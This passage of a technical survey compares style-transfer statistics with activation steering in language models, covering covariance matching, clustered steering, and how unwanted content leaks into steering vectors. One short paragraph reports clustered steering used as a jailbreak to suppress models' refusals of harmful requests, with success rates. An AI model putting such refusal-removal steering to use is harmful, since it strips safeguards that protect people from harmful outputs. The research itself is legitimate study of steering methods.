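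Matching the correlations between channels adds constraints, but not enough to determine the variances. Risser and colleagues looked for affine changes to the features that would alter the variances but preserve the Gram matrix, which holds these correlations. For 64 channels, such a change has 4,160 free parameters but must meet only 2,144 conditions. Their numerical search found a solution every time.

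To remedy this, they also matched the whole histogram of each channel. Comparing the two histograms directly would not work, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never moves a value from one bin to another, so the comparison doesn't show which way to change the pixel. Instead, they remapped the output's activations so that their histogram equalled the painting's, held the remapped values fixed as targets, and penalised the squared distance between each activation and its target.

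Matching histograms alone gave steadier brightness but broke up some small structures. Matching both histograms and Gram matrices produced the best textures. The combined method needed about 700 steps, while the Gatys method was still sometimes unstable after 1,000. The evidence for better quality is a set of pictures to compare by eye, and some of the improvement may come from also building each picture from coarse to fine.

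Steering with a difference of means avoids this instability because it sets the mean directly. MiMiC also avoids it, because it matches the mean and the covariance separately. A steering method trained to match raw second moments would have the same problem.

### Higher moments in style transfer

Distributions with the same mean and variance can still have different shapes. In the last section's example, the target values were 0, 0 and 3, and AdaIN produced −0.73, 1 and 2.73. The third central moment, which is the average cubed distance from the mean, is 2 for the target and 0 for AdaIN's output, because the target is lopsided and the output is symmetric.

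*In the light of feature distributions* adds higher moments to the style loss. For each channel, it compares the mean and the second to fifth central moments, then adds up the differences. Subtracting the mean first prevents the trade-off that occurs with Gram matrices. The method also maps every activation to a value between 0 and 1, because its guarantee that matching all moments means matching the distribution holds only for bounded values. It ignores correlations between channels to save computation.

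To test it, 56 people cast more than 2,700 votes. Each time they saw six versions of the same picture in random order and picked the one that best transferred the style:

| Method | What it matches | How it makes the picture | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central moments | First five moments of each channel | Search over pixels | 21.7% |
| Gatys | Gram matrices | Search over pixels | 19.7% |
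| Optimal style transfer | Mean and covariance, with least movement | One pass | 19.3% |
| Whitening and colouring | Mean and covariance | One pass | 17.1% |
| Mean and standard deviation loss | Mean and spread of each channel | Search over pixels | 16.3% |
| AdaIN | Mean and spread of each channel | One pass | 5.7% |

The fairest test of higher moments is against the loss that uses only the mean and standard deviation, since both methods search over pixels and treat each channel separately. Higher moments won that comparison by 587 votes to 443, a lead too large to be chance if the votes were independent. Their lead over the Gatys method was 54 votes, with a standard error of about 33, so it could easily be luck. But each person voted dozens of times, so the votes are not independent, and both results are less certain than they would be if they were.

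The rest of the method also matters. AdaIN and the mean and standard deviation loss match the same statistics, but the loss, which uses a slower search, received almost three times as many votes in the table. How a method applies a map can easily affect the results more than choosing a richer map does.

When individual moments were switched on and off, odd moments mostly affected brightness and contrast, and even ones mostly changed colour and fine texture, but moments did not match visual qualities neatly. The fifth moment still made a visible difference.

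If a few more moments help, matching the whole distribution of each channel might help more. *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this by matching sorted values inside the network. This takes a single step and little compute, unlike a search over moments. Zhang and colleagues tested it on style transfer and on domain generalisation, which means training a model on several domains so that it works on one it has never seen. They reported the best results at the time on both, so the same operation helped with how pictures look and with how well a classifier handles new kinds of image.

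### Matching covariances in language models

Singh and colleagues tested MiMiC against a plain mean shift on three tasks, with very different results.

One task was to predict which of 28 professions a person had from a short biography. A classifier trained on such data may recognise male surgeons more often than female surgeons. For each profession, the gap is the percentage of women classified correctly minus the percentage of men classified correctly, and the overall score is the root mean square of these gaps. Singh and colleagues took one activation vector per biography, moved the men's vectors so that their statistics matched those of the women's vectors, and trained a new linear classifier on the result.

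| Model | Gap, unchanged | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

On Llama2-7b, matching the means barely reduced the gap, while matching the covariance as well reduced it by about 40%. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

Covariance can affect what share of each group scores above a classifier's threshold, even when the groups' means are equal. Suppose the scores of two groups both follow a bell curve with mean 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 2. With a threshold of 1, about 16% of the first group and 31% of the second would score above it. Matching the covariances also removed a more general trace of gender. After matching, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as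 expected by chance in this dataset.

This experiment produces a classifier, as CORAL does, and involves no text generation. So the clearest success for covariance matching in language models comes from a use already established in domain adaptation.

The benefit disappeared in a similar task with tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Singh and colleagues built ten versions of the dataset, in which dialect predicted positive or negative sentiment more and more strongly, and measured the gap between dialects. Matching only the mean reduced the gap about as much as matching both the mean and covariance, and it left a smaller gap in seven of the ten versions. In the most skewed version, the gap fell from 0.193 to 0.069 with the mean alone and to 0.086 with both. Accuracy fell from 91% to 65% with either method, because a classifier could no longer use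 dialect to guess the sentiment.

They steered GPT-2 large away from toxic language by changing its last hidden activation at each step. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score, and averaged these scores over 10,000 prompts. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less accurately. A larger model's perplexity on the continuations roughly measures their fluency. The steered model's own perplexity on Wikipedia text shows how much steering damages ordinary prediction.

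| Statistics matched | Activations changed | Worst-case toxicity | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean | Closer to the toxic mean | 0.33 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean and covariance | Closer to the toxic mean | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean | All | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance | All | 0.17 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

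In the main comparison, between the second and third rows, covariance matching lowers toxicity further but makes the continuations somewhat less fluent. Applying the simple shift to every activation (fourth row) gives about the same toxicity as covariance matching, with slightly less fluent continuations and slightly less damage on Wikipedia text. The apparent benefit of covariance matching may therefore come mostly from changing the activations more, rather than from matching more statistics.

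The last row shows why MiMiC should be applied only to toxic activations. The map is built to turn toxic statistics into non-toxic ones, but it also changes the statistics of activations that are already non-toxic. Suppose toxic activations have variance 1 in some direction and non-toxic ones have variance 4. The map doubles distances from the mean, which raises the variance of the toxic activations to 4, as intended, but raises that of the non-toxic ones to 16. A mean shift can also move activations unnecessarily, but it preserves the distances between them.

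### Why a few hundred texts are not enough

A covariance matrix is much harder to estimate than a mean. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates in its residual stream, so a mean has 2,304 entries. With 300 texts, the standard error of each entry is only about 6% of that coordinate's standard deviation. The covariance matrix has 2,655,360 distinct entries to estimate from the same texts.

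Once their mean is subtracted, 300 activation vectors span at most 299 directions. In the remaining 2,005 or more, the estimated variance is zero, even though activations from new texts will vary there. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, and MiMiC's formula includes the same division, so neither is defined without some adjustment. Singh and colleagues assume in their theorem that both covariance matrices have full rank, and they reduced the Llama2-7b activations to 768 dimensions before the gender experiment.

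More texts help only slowly. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we have 9,216 independent texts, four for each coordinate. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, the estimated variances would still range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening with this estimate would double some directions and shrink others by a third, although the correct map would leave every direction unchanged. Real activations have much of their variance in fewer directions, which makes those directions easier to estimate. The low-variance directions remain a problem because whitening divides by their small standard deviations, which magnifies the errors.

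Style transfer has an advantage because every position in an image counts as a sample. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the fourth block of VGG-19 has 512 channels and 4,096 positions, so even one painting gives eight times as many samples as channels, although neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image. A steering method that averages each text into one vector has far fewer samples. It can treat each token as a sample instead, but tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 30,000 tokens contain less information than 30,000 separate texts.

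Domain generalisation has the same difficulty, since the number of features easily exceeds the number of examples in a training batch. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) includes an impossibility theorem for matching high-dimensional distributions from limited samples. The paper's remedy is to match sorted values across domains, one dimension at a time.

Rodríguez and colleagues had only hundreds of sentences for each behaviour, which is one reason Linear-AcT also treats each coordinate separately. They had a reason to rescale coordinates as well as shift them, since many coordinates in Gemma-2-2B have a different standard deviation for toxic and non-toxic sentences. A mean shift can't correct this difference and may move some activations outside the range the model normally produces.

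A few hundred sentences still give poor estimates of the extremes of each distribution. When the aim is to reduce a behaviour, Linear-AcT therefore changes a value only if it lies between the smallest and largest source values in the sample. Changing one layer also alters the statistics of all later layers, so Linear-AcT fits its maps in layer order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next one.

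Without tuning for each task, Linear-AcT matched or outperformed earlier steering methods at reducing toxicity, inducing chosen concepts and making answers more truthful. The added scale may not be responsible, because many of the older methods change one selected layer and compute their vectors from the last token, whereas Linear-AcT changes every layer and averages over all tokens. Mean-AcT, by the same authors, also changes every layer and averages over all tokens but only shifts the mean, so it is a better baseline for testing whether matching more than the mean helps.

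Scaling each coordinate separately still makes the result depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes, so it may miss important directions. The practical alternative is to match the full covariance, which there isn't enough data to estimate reliably.

### Moving clusters separately

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, tried to match more of the distribution in another way. Toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, and if these occupy different regions of activation space, a single vector may suit none of them well. Their method, CHaRS, moves each region separately:

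1. Group the source activations into clusters, and do the same with the target activations.
2. Compute a transport plan, which specifies how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. The plan favours nearby pairs, and a setting determines how much it blurs the pairing.
3. For each source cluster, average the centres of the target clusters it goes to, weighted by the plan. The displacement is the vector from the cluster's own centre to this average.
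4. During generation, move each activation along a mixture of the displacements, giving more weight to nearby clusters.

In theory, each pair of clusters could have its own covariance map. Abdullaev and colleagues decided against this because covariances estimated from limited samples are noisy and the maps require a lot of computation. Every cluster therefore gets a plain shift, and with one cluster CHaRS is the same as difference-of-means steering.

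In tests on jailbreaking, where steering is meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, CHaRS beat adding a single vector on all seven models. The largest gain was on Gemma-2-9B, where the success rate rose from 91% to 98%. That is a difference of seven requests out of 104, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any one result.

### One vector or many?

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, asked how much of CHaRS is still a difference of means. The starting point is an identity that Makarov credits to earlier work by Courty and colleagues on optimal transport for domain adaptation. Let $p_i$ be the share of source activations in cluster $i$, and $D_i$ that cluster's displacement. Then, for any transport plan,

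$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

The proof takes only a few steps. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the share of all activations that the plan sends from source cluster $i$, with centre $m_i$, to target cluster $j$, with centre $n_j$. The displacement is $D_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}n_j-m_i$. Multiplying by $p_i$ and adding up over the source clusters gives

$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i\pi_{ij}\Big)n_j-\sum_i p_im_i$$

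The sum in brackets is the total arriving at target cluster $j$, which must equal that cluster's share of the target activations. The first term is therefore the target mean, and the second is the source mean.

For example, suppose three quarters of the source activations are at 0 and one quarter are at 4, while three quarters of the target activations are at 2 and one quarter are at 10. The means are 1 and 4, which differ by 3. A sharp plan sends 0 to 2 and 4 to 10, with displacements of 2 and 6. A fully blurred plan sends both source clusters to the target mean of 4, with displacements of 4 and 0. Weighted by cluster size, the displacements average 3 under both plans, the same as the difference in means.

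The choice of plan can therefore change the shift only for activations whose weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the example, an activation with half its weight on each cluster moves by 4 under the sharp plan and by 2 under the blurred one. An activation with weights of three quarters and one quarter moves by 3 under both plans.

With the CHaRS code's toxicity settings, the weights stay close to the cluster sizes. The method averages each text before clustering, so the four cluster centres lie close together and far from any single token. Before accounting for cluster size, the nearest cluster typically gets only 1.11 to 1.29 times the weight of the farthest. The average movement is within about 3% of the difference of means.

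To see whether this small difference affects the text, Makarov compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, steering at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. Makarov ran eight equivalence tests, covering both models, two strengths, and both toxicity and perplexity. The margins, set in advance, were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The two methods were equivalent within these margins in all eight tests, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference. In a separate run that steered a single layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced the same continuation for about half the prompts.

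These results concern toxicity, so they don't contradict the gains on jailbreaking, where Abdullaev and colleagues cluster the last tokens of the instructions instead of averages over whole texts. They cast doubt on the CHaRS paper's report of 21% less toxicity than Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B. Makarov found no such advantage with the same code, but used different prompts, toxicity classifiers and rules for choosing the next word.

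The identity also suggests how to build a clustered map that differs from the difference of means. Makarov fitted one on individual tokens, with 32 clusters, a sharp plan and weights that strongly favour the nearest clusters. A control used the same clusters and plan but weighted the clusters almost evenly, regardless of their size. It therefore gives every token nearly the same push, which is close to the difference of means but not identical to it. The table compares these maps with difference-of-means steering at strength 3. A map that pushes harder usually lowers both toxicity and fluency, so the perplexity columns compare each map with difference-of-means steering at the strength that gives equal toxicity.

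| Map | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Granite | Perplexity at equal toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity at equal toxicity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS default settings | +2% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| 32 clusters, favouring the nearest | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| 4 clusters, favouring the nearest | −31% | −18% | −2.9% | +1.9% |
| 32 clusters, nearly constant push | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

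The map with 32 clusters and strongly local weights clearly beats the mean shift here. Out of 3,000 continuations on Gemma, 50 scored as toxic with the mean shift and 26 with the map. On Granite, the counts were 128 and 30. The advantage persisted when Makarov compressed the models' weights to eight or four bits. But it appears only with strong steering, and at strength 1 the two methods did not differ significantly. Even at strength 3, the mean shift alone removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite, so the map's further reductions are large only as percentages of the small amount that remained.

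The result on Gemma also depends on which classifier is used. The main toxicity classifier, which was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, showed a 39% advantage. A classifier for offensive language showed 9%, and one for implicit hate speech showed 21%, which was not statistically significant. On Granite, the advantage held up with both of these other classifiers.

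The nearly constant map gets much of the improvement without treating tokens differently. Its push is 4 to 10% longer than the difference of means, measured along that difference, and it also points in a slightly different direction. On Gemma, toxicity was not significantly lower with the locally weighted map than with this control. On Granite it was, but the two maps differ in whether they use the cluster sizes as well as in how local their weights are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of moving tokens separately.

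Along the difference of means, the local map pushes toxic words only 1 to 6% more than ordinary steering does, and it pushes function words and punctuation 11 to 17% less. It also gives each token its own sideways push. Makarov did not remove any of these parts to find out which one lowers toxicity.

A richer map can also fail in more ways. When Makarov used the blurrier plan from the CHaRS code with the same local weights, the text at strength 3 collapsed into repeated fragments. On Gemma, the share of distinct four-word sequences in a continuation fell from about 0.9 to 0.53. The damage didn't show up in perplexity, which improved from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3 because short loops are easy to predict.

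Adding the local map's average push to every token as one fixed vector would directly test whether moving clusters separately helps. Makarov did not run this test or try simpler ways of pairing the clusters. The gain at high strength may therefore come from moving clusters separately, or just from finding a better single direction than the difference of means.

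## How does content get mixed into a style, and what keeps it out?

Content gets mixed into a style because the statistics that describe the style also describe whatever else its examples have in common. A steering vector built mostly from texts on one topic pushes a model towards that topic as well as towards the intended behaviour. Adding more texts of the same sort doesn't help, because the topic remains in their average. Choosing examples that differ only in style does help, as does removing the unwanted directions from the vector afterwards. In experiments on language models, the gains have ranged from large to barely detectable.

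Style transfer researchers use "content leakage" for two faults. The photograph can lose its own structure, or objects from the painting can appear in the result. The equivalent of the second fault is the main problem in steering.

### Losing the photograph

In *ArtFlow*, An, Huang and colleagues (2021) repeated style transfer to test whether it lost a photograph's structure. They transferred a painting's style to a photograph, then transferred the same style to the result, and so on for 20 rounds. They tried AdaIN, whitening and colouring, and Avatar-Net, which replaces each patch of the photograph's features with the most similar patch from the painting. All three methods gave good pictures after one round, but after 20, hardly any detail of the photograph was recognisable.

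An and colleagues found three causes. All three methods suffer from decoder error because the pooling layers of VGG-19 discard information about exact position. The decoder therefore can't restore the picture perfectly, and its errors add up over the rounds. AdaIN also has a biased decoder, because it is trained to match styles as well as to reproduce content. When An and colleagues passed a picture through AdaIN's encoder and decoder 50 times without transferring any style, artistic patterns gradually appeared anyway. In Avatar-Net, the transfer step itself is biased, because it replaces the photograph's patches with the painting's and the original patches can't be recovered.

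The formulas for AdaIN and for whitening and colouring do not cause the problem. An and colleagues prove that both preserve content, if content means what is left of the activations after normalising or whitening them. For AdaIN, if $z$ is the photograph's normalised channel, the output is $\sigma(y)z+\mu(y)$, and normalising that gives $z$ again. With a perfect encoder and decoder, 20 rounds with the same painting would give the same picture as one, because after the first round the activations would already have the painting's mean and standard deviation.

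ArtFlow achieves this with a reversible network. One of its layers splits the channels into two halves, leaves one half unchanged, and adds a quantity computed from that half to the other. To undo the layer, the network computes the same quantity again and subtracts it. But the guarantee covers only what the method defines as content. AdaIN treats every channel's average as style and replaces it, even if that average helps to show that a photograph contains sky.

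Steering doesn't have to rebuild its input from activations, so it has no direct counterpart to decoder error. But adding a fixed vector a second time moves the activations just as far again, whereas repeating AdaIN with the same style statistics has no further effect on the features.

### Carrying content in from the examples

Transferring the style of *Starry Night* also transfers its stars, because a Gram matrix has no separate entries for objects and brushstrokes. A shape that recurs often enough in a painting raises the same sums in the matrix as a texture does.

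Steering vectors have the same problem, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a text's activation is the sum of a constant part, a vector $\delta$ if the text has the wanted behaviour, a vector $u$ if it is about a certain topic, and random variation that averages out. Let $p_+$ be the share of texts on that topic among those with the behaviour, and $p_-$ the share among those without it. Then

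$$\mu_+-\mu_-=\delta+(p_+-p_-)\,u$$

The topic cancels only if it appears in the same share of texts in both sets. Suppose $u$ is three times as long as $\delta$ and perpendicular to it, and the shares are 90% and 20%. The vector then contains 2.1 units of topic for every unit of behaviour, and its cosine with the topic direction is 0.90. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Adding more texts in the same proportions would not change this. Every other property that differs between the sets adds a similar term.

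Covariances pick up unwanted properties in the same way, so matching more statistics doesn't solve the problem. Moving activations as little as possible doesn't solve it either, because this takes the target statistics as given. Domain adaptation has a similar problem when the two domains contain different proportions of each class.

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, show the effect in an image generator. They add a difference of means to the output of the generator's text encoder, which turns a written description into activations. When the examples for "old" are mostly old men, making the person in a picture older also changes their gender. Ekin and Gandelsman illustrate this with pictures but don't measure how often it happens.

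Texts can differ in many properties besides topic, and *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the way the task is framed. Running a vector through the model's final layer, which converts it into a score for each word, can reveal some of the unwanted content. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) did this with vectors meant to produce date-related programming. The top words were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests" for the ordinary difference of means, and fragments of code for handling dates for the paper's own corrected vector.

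### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues also measured how an unbalanced mix of topics in the training data affects steering. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark whose concepts include fishing terms and references to islands, and sorted the training instructions into five topic clusters. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

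Their baseline vector is the mean of the target concept minus the average of all the class means, which they call the grand mean. This differs slightly from a plain difference of means, which subtracts the mean of one other set. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

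| Vector | Training examples | Score | Cosine with the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | Natural mix | 0.565 | |
| Mean-based | 90% from one topic | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Mean-based, projected by the new method | 90% from one topic | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Mean-based, known topic direction removed | 90% from one topic | 0.583 | 0 |

The planted topic cut the baseline's score by 46%. A cosine of 0.849 means about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic, so most of the push went in the wrong direction. Projection used no topic labels but recovered about 86% as much as removing the known topic direction did. On the natural mix, projection raised the score only from 0.565 to about 0.62, so most of its benefit in this experiment came from countering the planted topic.

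### Contrastive covariance steering

The method behind these results, contrastive covariance steering, looks for directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. It needs labelled examples of several concepts:

1. Average the activations of each concept, then average those means to get the grand mean $\mu_G$.
2. For each concept $c$, compute the scatter matrix $S_c=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top$. Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within the concept and $\delta_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$ is its displacement from the grand mean.
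3. For the target $t$, compute $A_t=S_t-r\bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the average scatter of the other concepts and $r$ sets how heavily to penalise it.
4. Take the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. These are the perpendicular directions in which the target's scatter exceeds the penalty by the most.
5. Project $\delta_t$ onto those directions, scale the result to length 1, and use it as the steering vector.

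For example, take one direction for the concept and one for a topic. Let the target's displacement be (1, 2), with a large second component because most of its texts share the topic. If its variances within the class are 1 and 0.5, its scatter is

$$S_t=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The other concepts cover many topics, so let their average scatter be 0.5 along the concept and 6 along the topic. With $r=1$, this gives

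$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&2\\2&-1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is (0.89, 0.45), and projecting the displacement onto it gives (1.6, 0.8). The projection lowers the displacement's cosine with the topic from 0.89 to 0.45. Raising $r$ to 3 lowers it further, to 0.14.

The method only works if the unwanted topic also varies among the other concepts, because it cannot distinguish content that appears only alongside the target from the target itself. If the other concepts' scatter along the topic were 0.5 instead of 6, the leading eigenvector at $r=1$ would be (0.48, 0.87), and the vector would keep almost all of the topic.

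Unlike whitening, the method never divides by an estimated variance, but Xenos and colleagues warn that the scatter estimates still become unreliable with very few examples.

Across three models and four benchmarks, contrastive covariance steering scored higher than the other six steering methods tested. On AxBench, it beat the difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points. Projection accounts for much of this lead, since it added 0.28 to 0.36 points when applied to the plain difference of means and 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to the vector from the grand mean.

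Tuning also accounts for some of the method's lead. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, whereas the difference of means has no such settings. With $k=32$ and $r=1$ for every concept, the method still led in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19 points. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods.

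They also steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations, in which the model built on its own steered replies. This is loosely analogous to the repeated stylisation in ArtFlow. With the difference of means, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the text became repetitive. With contrastive covariance steering, it fell from 93% to 80%. The test covered five concepts and 30 conversations per method, and the difference of means started far behind.

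### When the answer itself leaks in

In a test of logical reasoning, the unwanted property was the answer itself. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" almost every time. It was therefore nearly always right that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but it never identified Alice being married to herself as a contradiction.

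To fix this, Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. The paper describes these sets in two incompatible ways. According to its appendix, both consisted of contradictions, 100 that the model had classified correctly with the help of worked examples and 100 that it had misclassified. If so, the questions were well matched, but every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". The difference of means would then have contained a preference for one word over the other, whether or not it contained anything about logic.

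The vector seems to have pushed the model toward answering "contradiction" rather than repaired its reasoning. Adding it only on contradiction questions raised accuracy there to 100%. But when Yuan and Vlachos then applied it to 500 questions of the kinds the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction".

The most direct evidence is that adding the vector only at the final label fixed all of the contradictions, while adding it only as the model wrote out its reasoning fixed none. Raising the score of the label word by a constant, with no steering, gave the same accuracy on the contradictions and on three other reasoning tests.

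Yuan and Vlachos's results don't support their further claim that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the other answers. At strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, they report 100% accuracy on a set where the unsteered model scored 69.6%, and the collapse appears only at 1.5.

A preference for a label could produce this pattern. Suppose the score for "contradiction" is 1 point below the score for "entailment" on true contradictions and 4 points below it on everything else. Adding 2 points to the "contradiction" score corrects every answer, and adding 5 turns every answer into "contradiction". So the audit is good evidence that the vector acts on the label, but not that it does harm at every strength.

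Multiple-choice prompts carry a similar risk. If the answer that shows the behaviour is always option A, the difference of means will contain a preference for the letter A. Swapping the options in half of the questions cancels it.

### Matching the content beforehand

The most reliable way to make topics cancel is to use the same content on both sides of the comparison. This works without knowing which direction in the activations represents which topic, but pairs with the same content are hard to find.

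In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) created steering vectors for the writing style of individual researchers, who mostly write about their own subjects. For each of three abstracts by a researcher, they gave Qwen3-4B an outline of the same paper and had it write an abstract in its default style. The steering vector is the mean activation on the researcher's abstracts minus the mean on the model's versions.

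They measured style with a classifier that guesses which of 203 authors wrote an abstract:

| Abstracts | Attributed to the right author |
|---|---|
| Written by the model without steering | 31.0% |
| Written by the model with steering | 34.5% |
| Written by the author | 53.2% |

Random guessing would score 0.5%, so the 31.0% in the first row comes almost entirely from content. Steering added 3.5 points, or seven abstracts out of 203. That is about a sixth of the gap between the first and last rows. Steering added 3.3 points on authors the classifier had never seen. The steered abstracts stayed on topic about as often as the unsteered ones.

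The benefit of matching itself is even less certain. On a validation set, the matched vectors scored 36.0%, about four abstracts better than the 34.0% for Konen and colleagues' method, which subtracts the average of texts in other styles.

Matching also introduced a new difference, because a person wrote one side of every pair and a model wrote the other. Each vector is the sum of how its author differs from the average author and how the average author differs from the model. Only the first part is individual style. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that a general shift towards human writing could explain the results of two other methods in their paper, which train networks to produce the steering, and it could explain the results here too. Subtracting the average vector over all authors would remove the shared part, but they don't report trying this.

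Single words have no natural pair of texts to compare, so Wang and colleagues used clues from a guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt lists the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the other lists money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both prompts in the same subject area. Automatic filters remove pairs that reveal the answer or differ too much in length, leaving about 130 of every 500 pairs.

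On Llama-3.1-8B, the intended shift scored 1.28 out of 2 in sentences that already called for the target word and 0.66 in sentences that called for the source word. In sentences on unrelated subjects it scored 0.18 and perplexity barely rose, so the vectors had little effect where they weren't wanted. The comparison method, which subtracted the two words' input embeddings, did much worse. But it used no prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared clues contributed.

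Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues match activations instead of texts in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026). For each token's activation in the texts that show the behaviour, they find the most similar activation in the texts that don't, and take the difference. The same activation from the second set can be used in several pairs, so the average of these differences generally doesn't equal the difference between the two sets' means. Those quantities are equal when Panickssery and colleagues pair their questions one to one.

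A small network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the differences into a few recurring directions. In a vector for unsafe answers, Hiramatsu and colleagues found directions related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour. Their method assumes that the most similar activation shares the same token and subject matter. That is less likely when the two sets have little in common, as with the medical questions and general instructions they also compared.

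When exact pairs aren't available, balanced sets are an easier option. Ekin and Gandelsman have a language model write prompts such as "a young person" and "an old person", with gender and similar attributes balanced. They then average only the activations of the words "young" and "old". In their example, this changes age with much less effect on gender. But balancing only controls for the attributes that a person or language model identifies.

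### Removing content afterwards

Some vectors come from texts that nobody can pair or balance. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce how often a small reasoning model stops to recheck its work. An existing method takes the average activation of paragraphs that contain words such as "wait" or "verify" and subtracts that of the other paragraphs. The model tends to recheck its work at difficult points, so the vector also contains information about the difficulty and subject of the problem.

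To estimate that content, Zhuang and colleagues ran 100 mathematics questions through the model without solutions, averaged the activations for each question, and found the four directions in which these averages varied most. They then projected those directions out of the steering vector.

On 500 test problems with a short limit on answer length, this raised accuracy from 42.6% to 44.2%, or eight problems. Mislabelled examples did more harm here than leaked content. When the model continued ten times from just before each of the 541 marked paragraphs, it usually didn't stop to doubt itself again, and it did so at least eight times for only 36 of them. Building the vector from those 36 raised accuracy to 49.6%. Adding the projection brought it to 50.4%, a further four problems, which could easily be chance.

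The projection also left some of the content in place. A classifier could still identify a question's branch of mathematics from its activation 25% of the time, compared with 65% before the projection and about 14% by chance. Removing 16 directions instead of four eliminated this information, but removing each extra direction might also take away part of the behaviour.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it can miss |
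|---|---|---|
| Content-matched pairs | The same content exists with and without the style | Differences that the pairing creates, such as human against machine authorship |
| Balanced sets | Someone can name the unwanted properties | Properties that nobody named |
| Contrastive subspace | Other concepts vary in the same unwanted ways | Content that occurs only with the target |
| Projecting out directions estimated from content alone | A few directions hold the content | Content in other directions |
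| Removing a known direction | Someone has labelled the unwanted property | Everything else |

### When projection removes the wanted signal

The first two remedies in the table change the examples, while the other three remove part of the vector. Removal is safe only if the unwanted directions are perpendicular to the wanted one. If their cosine is $c$, projecting out the unwanted direction leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the wanted vector's length, which is 95% at a cosine of 0.3, 80% at 0.6 and 44% at 0.9. A higher steering strength restores the length, but the vector's direction still differs from the intended one.

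Style and content are likely to overlap when a style usually occurs with a particular subject, as legal language does with legal topics. The overlap is complete when the concept is itself a topic, so projecting a fishing topic out of a vector for fishing terms would leave little to steer with.

Contrastive covariance steering has this problem when the other concepts resemble the target, because it then penalises what they share. Xenos and colleagues found that scores improved as they added unrelated concepts for comparison, up to 20, but dropped with 50. They suggest that a larger pool brings in noise or concepts correlated with the target.

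The settings they selected for seven emotions fit this explanation. For happiness, the only clearly pleasant emotion of the seven, their tuning gave a strong penalty of 10 to 30 on all three models. For anger, contempt, fear and sadness, it gave no penalty in 5 of the 12 combinations of emotion and model. Unpleasant emotions probably share a direction for unpleasantness, and a vector for anger has to include that direction even though fear and sadness also vary along it.

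## How do a few extreme activations distort the statistics?

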